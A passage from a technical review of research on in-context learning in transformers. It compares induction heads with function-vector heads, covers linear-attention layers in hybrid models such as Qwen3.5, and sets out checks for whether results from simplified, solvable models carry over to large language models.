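Some researchers measure in-context learning by the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Many others use the term to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt shows several input-output pairs and the model completes a new one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the loss difference and few-shot performance depend on different attention heads.

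The second kind of head produces what Todd and colleagues call a function vector, a compact representation of a task such as giving a word's opposite. To find these heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for one task, then shuffle the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer show the task. If replacing a head's output on the shuffled prompt with its average raises the probability of the correct answer, the head carries information about the task. In most of the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, adding the summed outputs of the strongest of these heads as the model processed a shuffled prompt restored most of the lost accuracy.

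The output of a function-vector head specifies which task later layers should perform, whereas an induction head copies a token. In the simplified models, the closest counterpart to a function-vector head is the task vector of Gibson and colleagues, which identifies a memorized Markov chain.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. The scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads.

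That correlation affects the results of removing heads. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1 to 20% of the heads with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks. Removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. But when they kept the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads was no worse than removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

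The result was the opposite for the loss difference between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though less clearly in larger models. Earlier studies that credited induction heads with in-context learning had thus often measured something other than few-shot accuracy, or had removed heads that were both induction and function-vector heads.

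In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

They suggest that induction heads are a stepping stone to the more effective mechanism. They also consider that these heads may carry out both mechanisms, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Testing whether the model needed its induction heads earlier would require suppressing them during training, as experimenters have done in small transformers. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did, which is at least consistent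 with induction heads helping early on.

### Later tests on the two kinds of head

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three language models: an ordinary one, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, while induction heads mattered more for the loss difference. The effect of removing induction heads kept growing with position in the text, but the effect of removing function-vector heads soon levelled off. The grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary one did, so the balance depends on architecture as well as size.

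How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on the task. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing more than three induction heads effectively stopped a model from detecting repeated patterns in its prompt. When the prompt repeated a meaning instead, the model could compensate for losing some heads. The models in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* may have depended so heavily on induction heads because their artificial sequences contained no familiar task for a function vector to represent.

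### Linear attention in released models

Linear attention is used in working language models as well as in theory as a simplification. Without softmax, a layer can store the running sum $S = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ and multiply it by each new query instead of keeping every earlier token, so its memory use stays constant as the text grows. Several recent language models combine many linear-attention layers with a few softmax layers. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, list Qwen3.5, Granite 4.0, Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear among them.

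The layers in these models are more elaborate than those in the regression theory. The linear layers in Qwen3.5, called Gated DeltaNet, update the stored matrix at each token by

$$S \leftarrow \alpha S - \beta\,(\alpha S k - v)\,k^\top$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the input. Apart from the decay factor $\alpha$, this is one gradient step on the squared error $\tfrac12\|Sk - v\|^2$. The layer thus performs gradient descent by design. But it learns to map its own keys to its own values, and the trained weights decide what these are, so the update still isn't necessarily a step on the task in the prompt.

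Zeng and colleagues tested how hybrid models look up an item. The prompt lists eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asks for the value of one key. When they cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer in turn, its answers stayed at chance until the remaining layers included one particular softmax layer. Including that layer recovered 67% of the full model's advantage over chance. So a softmax layer does the lookup. This fits a result from von Oswald and colleagues, who could train their regression model to join inputs with separate labels only if its first layer used softmax.

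The linear layers supply the query. In the simplified induction head, the current token is the item to look up. Here the prompt ends with the start of an answer, so the model must first bring the key from the question to the final position. Zeng and colleagues took two prompts with the same list but different questions. At the final position only, they copied the output of the three linear layers just before the softmax layer from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying the stored matrices of these layers just before the last token worked equally well, while copying from any other group of linear layers had no effect.

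Removing the same three layers left accuracy at 100%. The softmax layer's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later softmax layers recovered the answer. A removal test alone would not have revealed what these layers do. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has less redundancy, removing the corresponding layers reduced accuracy to 13%.

The mechanism can work with more than one kind of linear layer. Zeng and colleagues put the layers from Qwen3.5-9B into a 7-billion-parameter Granite model, whose own linear layers use a different update rule, and connected them with fitted linear maps. Granite then answered 94% of the questions correctly, compared with none when its own layers were missing. The reverse exchange worked much less well, with an accuracy of 46%, compared with 35% with nothing in place of the missing layers and 75% for the intact model at the same depth.

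These experiments concern the lookup of a single item. They don't test whether the linear layers also combine information from many examples, as they do in the regression theory.

### Why regression results may not transfer

In the regression experiments, every training sequence is an example of the task the model is later tested on. A language model instead trains on text that only occasionally looks like a list of questions and answers. Shen and colleagues consider this difference large enough to give the two abilities different names. The theory also assumes properties that text doesn't have, such as inputs with one fixed covariance and tasks that favour no direction.

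Language models can also recognize tasks they have already learned. LLaMA-7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. If a task were a random direction in that space, eight examples would leave about 99.8% of the variance unexplained, by the formula for one layer of linear attention. Yet eight labelled reviews can be enough, because the model has already learned what a positive review is and the examples mainly show that the task is to identify positive reviews. Fine-tuning uses that earlier learning less effectively. Shen and colleagues reached 49% accuracy on film reviews by fine-tuning on eight examples, and 75% with 512.

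Even small transformers trained from scratch don't always learn the same method. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained them on linear regression, classification and predicting draws from an urn. In all three, the models switched between a predictor that memorizes the training tasks and one that generalizes to new tasks, as Raventós and colleagues had found for regression.

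Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly with a weighted average of the two predictors. The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is, with three constants fitted to the results. The weights therefore change with the number of tasks and the length of training. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large collection of text, so it is hard to decide which regression experiment a language model should resemble.

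A language model may use several mechanisms for the same prediction, whereas a simplified model usually has only one. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight of the small open models it examined, and switching off the strongest one impaired copying. But switching off the feed-forward layer next to it did about as much damage or more. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the feed-forward layer and by 1.41 without the head. Removing a whole feed-forward layer disrupts much besides copying, so the comparison doesn't establish that the layer takes part in the lookup. Still, we can't assume that a theory of attention alone covers everything copying depends on in these models.

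## How to judge whether a simplified result carries over

An explanation that works in one kind of model may not work in another. The gradient-descent account of in-context learning describes linear attention well but has little support in language models, while induction heads appear in both small and large models. For each theory, Zhao records the object it describes, the assumptions it needs and the phenomena it leaves out. The table below adds the largest model on which researchers tested each claim.

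| Case | Frozen, fixed, linear or removed | What the claim is about | Largest model tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Embeddings and most value and output matrices frozen, queries fixed, feed-forward layer linear | Order in which matrices learn | Two-layer transformer with every part trained | Training progressed similarly |
| Muşat and colleagues | Queries and keys merged, value matrices and feed-forward layers removed | Structure and timing of the induction head | Two-layer attention-only transformer (structure), three-number model (timing) | Structure held, timing untested in a fuller model |
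| Edelman and colleagues | Softmax and feed-forward layers removed | Path of training on Markov chains | Two-layer attention-only transformer | Odd-even pattern found, but the simplified model mostly lacks the plateau |
| Gibson and colleagues | Embeddings fixed, value matrices and feed-forward layers removed | Timing and cause of the induction head | Two attention layers with trained embeddings and a nonlinear output network | Timing held with SGD, failed with rotary encodings and AdamW |
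| Gradient-descent account (von Oswald, Dai and their colleagues) | Softmax and feed-forward layers removed | Method that training finds | Language model with 7 billion parameters | Held for linear attention, little support in language models |
| Zhang, Singh and colleagues | Softmax and feed-forward layers removed | Number of drops in the loss | The same layer with softmax | Held |
| Lu and colleagues | Softmax and feed-forward layers removed, all trained weights merged | Training data needed to generalize | Eight-layer GPT-2 model | Growth with dimension held, task threshold too low by a factor of about 2,000 |
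| Dong and colleagues | Queries and keys frozen | Abilities that need trained attention scores | Llama-type language model | Recall survived, perplexity rose |
| Karbevski and Mijoski | Queries fixed | Loss a language model can reach | 117 million parameters | Matched the ordinary model |
| Induction-head account (Olsson and colleagues) | Feed-forward layers removed in the causal tests | Cause of in-context learning | Language model with 7 billion parameters | Explains the loss difference between early and late tokens better than few-shot accuracy |

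The tests of how an induction head forms all use models with at most two layers. The claims that have been extended to large pretrained models are about what a trained model does, which researchers can test without retraining it.

### Five checks, in order

1. Does the claim concern a part that the researchers removed? A model without feed-forward layers can't show that those layers are unimportant, especially if the task gives them nothing to do. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, compare linear attention models that exchange the same total amount of information between tokens, either in one layer or spread over several. With Gaussian regression vectors and very long contexts, one layer without feed-forward layers does as well as any deeper model. They then let each regression vector follow a path through a binary tree. A tree of depth five has 31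 branching points, each with its own direction, but a path passes through only five. A deep model can find the first turn, use a feed-forward layer to decide what to measure next, and continue down the path. A one-layer model has to choose all its measurements in advance, so depth and feed-forward layers now help. Tests on Gaussian tasks alone would have missed this.

2. Does the simplified model reproduce the phenomenon, including its plateaus? Bai and Huang's layer fails this check because it has no plateau. The number of drops matters too. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained two-layer transformers on recall of paired items and saw a single drop, with both attention layers learning at the same time. This is compatible with the three-number model, in which the two attention strengths pass one half at different times but rise sharply together.

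3. Did the model predict something new that researchers then measured? The odd-even pattern in position weights meets this standard. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe another case, in which a network with nonlinear hidden units had to learn many separate skills, some of them more common in the data than others. A model made of products of two trained numbers, one product per skill, predicted when the network would learn each skill. The researchers had calibrated the model on the first skill only, so the later times were real predictions.

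4. Does the prediction survive when parts return one at a time, and when the optimiser or the data change? Restoring several parts at once leaves a failure with several possible causes. Gibson and colleagues explain why some restorations should be harmless. When the matching strength $\beta$ becomes a product of trained matrices, its growth rate is multiplied by the sum of its squared derivatives with respect to their entries. That sum depends on the size of the weights but not directly on the context length. Under plain gradient descent, the extra matrices should therefore change how long the plateau lasts but not how its length scales with context.

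5. Does intervening on the proposed cause have the predicted effect? The intervention needs a control, such as removing an equal number of random heads, and its details matter. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* replaced the outputs of induction heads with zeros, whereas Yin and Steinhardt used average outputs. Zeros also remove any constant signal that later layers have come to rely on, so they can exaggerate a head's importance.

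Failing one check limits a claim but doesn't refute everything else about the model. For example, Edelman and colleagues' model does badly on the second check but well on the third.

### Why matching loss curves prove little

A loss curve with one drop has few features: the heights of its two plateaus, and the time and steepness of the drop. The task largely determines the heights, and rescaling the time axis can make the drops line up. Steepness rarely helps tell rival models apart either. In the earlier example of multiplied numbers, products of two and three factors rose about equally fast, although their plateaus differed greatly in length.

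A scaling exponent is harder to match by accident, because rescaling time doesn't change the factor by which the plateau lengthens as the context grows. But researchers have to measure it over a wide range. Between 64 and 256 symbols, the Markov chain law $N/H_N$, where $H_N$ is the harmonic sum, roughly $\log N$, grows by the same factor as $N^{0.82}$. Zucchet and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.80 for a transformer trained with Adam to pick out one marked token and transform it, but the near match is probably a coincidence.

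A relation between exponents can carry over to the transformer even when their values do not. In the simplified model of that token-picking task, the plateau grows in proportion to $\sqrt d\; T/B$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, $d$ their dimension and $B$ the number of times the relevant token appears. In the transformer, it grew as $d^{1.29}\,(T/B)^{0.80}$. These exponents differ from the theory's, but the plateau still depended on $T$ and $B$ only through their ratio, as predicted.

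Interventions are even more informative, because they can distinguish between explanations that fit the same loss curve. For example, Gibson and colleagues predicted $t^2$ growth for their resampled sequences, a prediction that doesn't follow from the curve's shape.

### Two laws for the same mechanism

The recall model of Muşat and colleagues needs a time of order $N^2$ to form an induction head, and the Markov chain model of Gibson and colleagues needs a time of order $N/H_N$. Going from 64 to 256 multiplies the first by 16. Since $H_{64} \approx 4.74$ and $H_{256} \approx 6.12$, it multiplies the second by

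$$\frac{256/6.12}{64/4.74} \approx 3.1$$

The models differ in many ways:

| | Recall model | Markov chain model |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ counts | Pairs | Symbols |
| Useful evidence | One label, always in the last pair | Spread over the whole sequence |
| Tokens | New random vectors in every sequence | The same ten symbols |
| Output and loss | A vector, squared error | Probabilities, log loss (minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability) |
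| Output weights | Start at zero | Start at useful values |
| Position information | Random vectors, none for the query | A trained number for each distance |
| Formation time | All three numbers exceed one half | The loss drops sharply |

Some of these can't explain the gap. Counting tokens instead of pairs changes only a constant, and the output weight in the recall model grows in time of order $N$, which is too short to matter.

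The loss is a better candidate. Both derivations start from nearly uniform attention, which gives the right label in the recall task a share of $1/(2N)$. Let $c$ be the weight of the queried item in the copy that the untrained first layer makes at that label. A small $\beta$ then raises the label's share by about $\beta c/(2N)$. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to this increase. The gradient of the log loss is proportional to the increase divided by the share itself, so the factor $1/(2N)$ cancels:

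$$\text{squared error: } \frac{d\beta}{dt} \propto \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \text{log loss: } \frac{d\beta}{dt} \propto c$$

If the query always repeats the last item, $c$ is about $1/(2N)$. If it can repeat any item, $c$ averages $H_N/(2N)$, because labels near the start average over fewer tokens. In a Markov chain, the right symbol's share doesn't shrink as the sequence grows, so the choice of loss shouldn't affect the scaling. These estimates give the following growth in formation time from 64 to 256:

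| Task | Squared error | Log loss on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, query from the last pair | $N^2$, 16 times | $N$, 4 times |
| Recall, query from any pair | $N^2/H_N$, about 12 times | $N/H_N$, about 3.1 times |
| Markov chain | $N/H_N$, about 3.1 times | $N/H_N$, about 3.1 times |

The estimates are rough because they ignore copies of the item at other positions and assume that the output weights are already in place. If they are right, recall doesn't inherently take quadratic time, because a rare answer adds a factor of $N$ to the time under squared error but not under a log loss on probabilities.

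An experiment could test all six combinations with one model that has two softmax attention layers, merged query-key matrices, attention scores that start at zero, and fixed output weights that turn attention directly into probabilities. Using lengths from 32 to 512, large batches, and plain gradient descent at a single learning rate would keep noise and optimiser effects out of the comparison. The query must have no position information, because otherwise the model can copy the token before the query when the query repeats the last item. If switching the recall task to log loss reduces the factor from 16 to about 4, the loss explains most of the gap. If the factor stays near 16, the cause must be the task or something the estimate leaves out. A second round could add ordinary output scores, AdamW with small and large batches, and rotary encodings, one at a time.

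Existing measurements don't settle the matter. Zucchet and colleagues trained recall transformers with feed-forward layers and normalization. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, a factor of about 23 from 64 to 256 pairs. This exponent is close to the 2 in $N^2$, but it may be so for a different reason. The models used log loss, but a final softmax turned their scores into probabilities, so their output weights had to grow before log loss could help. Adam should also cancel a slowdown that comes only from small gradients, unless sampling noise dominates them. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is high because the model must learn two attention patterns together.

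The same experiments support an idea that Muşat and colleagues proposed but didn't test, that repetition acts like a shorter context. Repeating the queried item within the context made the induction head form up to four times as fast. Too much repetition encouraged the shortcut of predicting the most frequent label.

In language models the trend goes the other way. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2 models on web text and added published models of up to 7 billion parameters. With batch size $B$ and a context of $C$ tokens, the number of weight updates before induction heads appeared was approximately

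$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

and didn't depend significantly on model size. Going from 64 to 256 tokens reduces the number of updates by 58%, although the model reads 69% more text before the heads appear. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the earlier appearance to the larger number of tokens per update. By their own formula, this can't be the whole explanation. If the batch shrinks as the context grows, so that each update covers the same number of tokens, the number of updates still falls by about 29%.

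Both simplified laws assume the population loss, so neither includes an effect of batch size. Context length also has different effects in text, where a longer passage adds distractors but also repeated word pairs and more predictions to learn from. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

### The case for and against solvable models

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares solvable networks to the hydrogen atom in physics, a simple case that gives intuition about complicated ones. For example, plateaus appear even in networks with no nonlinear functions, so multiplying layers together is enough to produce them. This would be hard to establish with experiments on a full transformer.

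Researchers can also use solvable models to choose experiments. Some networks fit their training data long before they do well on new data, a delay called grokking. Researchers first found grokking on algorithmic tasks and initially linked it to them. Nam and colleagues use linear layers to explain it as a slow departure from lazy training. If they are right, the delay should disappear when the starting weights are small relative to the target. Experimenters removed the delay by scaling down the network's output, both in a network trained on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer doing modular addition.

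Solvable models also allow proofs of results that no number of training runs could establish, such as that one step of gradient descent is the best a linear attention layer can do on Gaussian regression tasks.

The main objection to simplified models is that their assumptions can already include the result. The model that predicted when a network learns each skill is given the finished skills as inputs, so it can't explain how a network discovers one. The 19-number theorem assumes data with nothing to memorize, so it can't explain when a model would memorize instead of forming an induction head. Researchers also choose tasks partly because the math is solvable, and Raj and Reddy show that the usual choice, Gaussian regression, can make depth look useless.

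Simon and colleagues, who advocate simplified models, concede that analyses of networks made linear in their weights often overestimate how much data learning requires, because these networks can't learn new features. They also expect a theory of realistic networks to break down in many small, handcrafted cases. If so, a two-layer model can fail to show a law that holds at scale, and can also show a law that doesn't hold at scale. Zhao warns that one phenomenon "may admit several incompatible idealizations", and the two timing laws may be an example.

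Nam and colleagues want researchers to prioritize layered structure over nonlinear functions "until its limits are fully explored", though they accept that some phenomena may need them. One such limit is already known for in-context learning, where the circuit that memorizes Markov chains needs a nonlinear layer before it averages over the sequence.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers three models with different levels of detail and recommends choosing among them by purpose. The purpose also determines how closely a model must resemble an ordinary transformer. One model without softmax that has an effect is enough to show that the effect doesn't require softmax, however unrealistic the model is otherwise. Ahn and colleagues showed this for Adam's advantage over SGD, using a linear attention model. To predict when an ability will appear in a particular transformer, a simplified model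 has to approximately match its loss, optimiser, position encoding and starting weights, because the timing depends on all of them.
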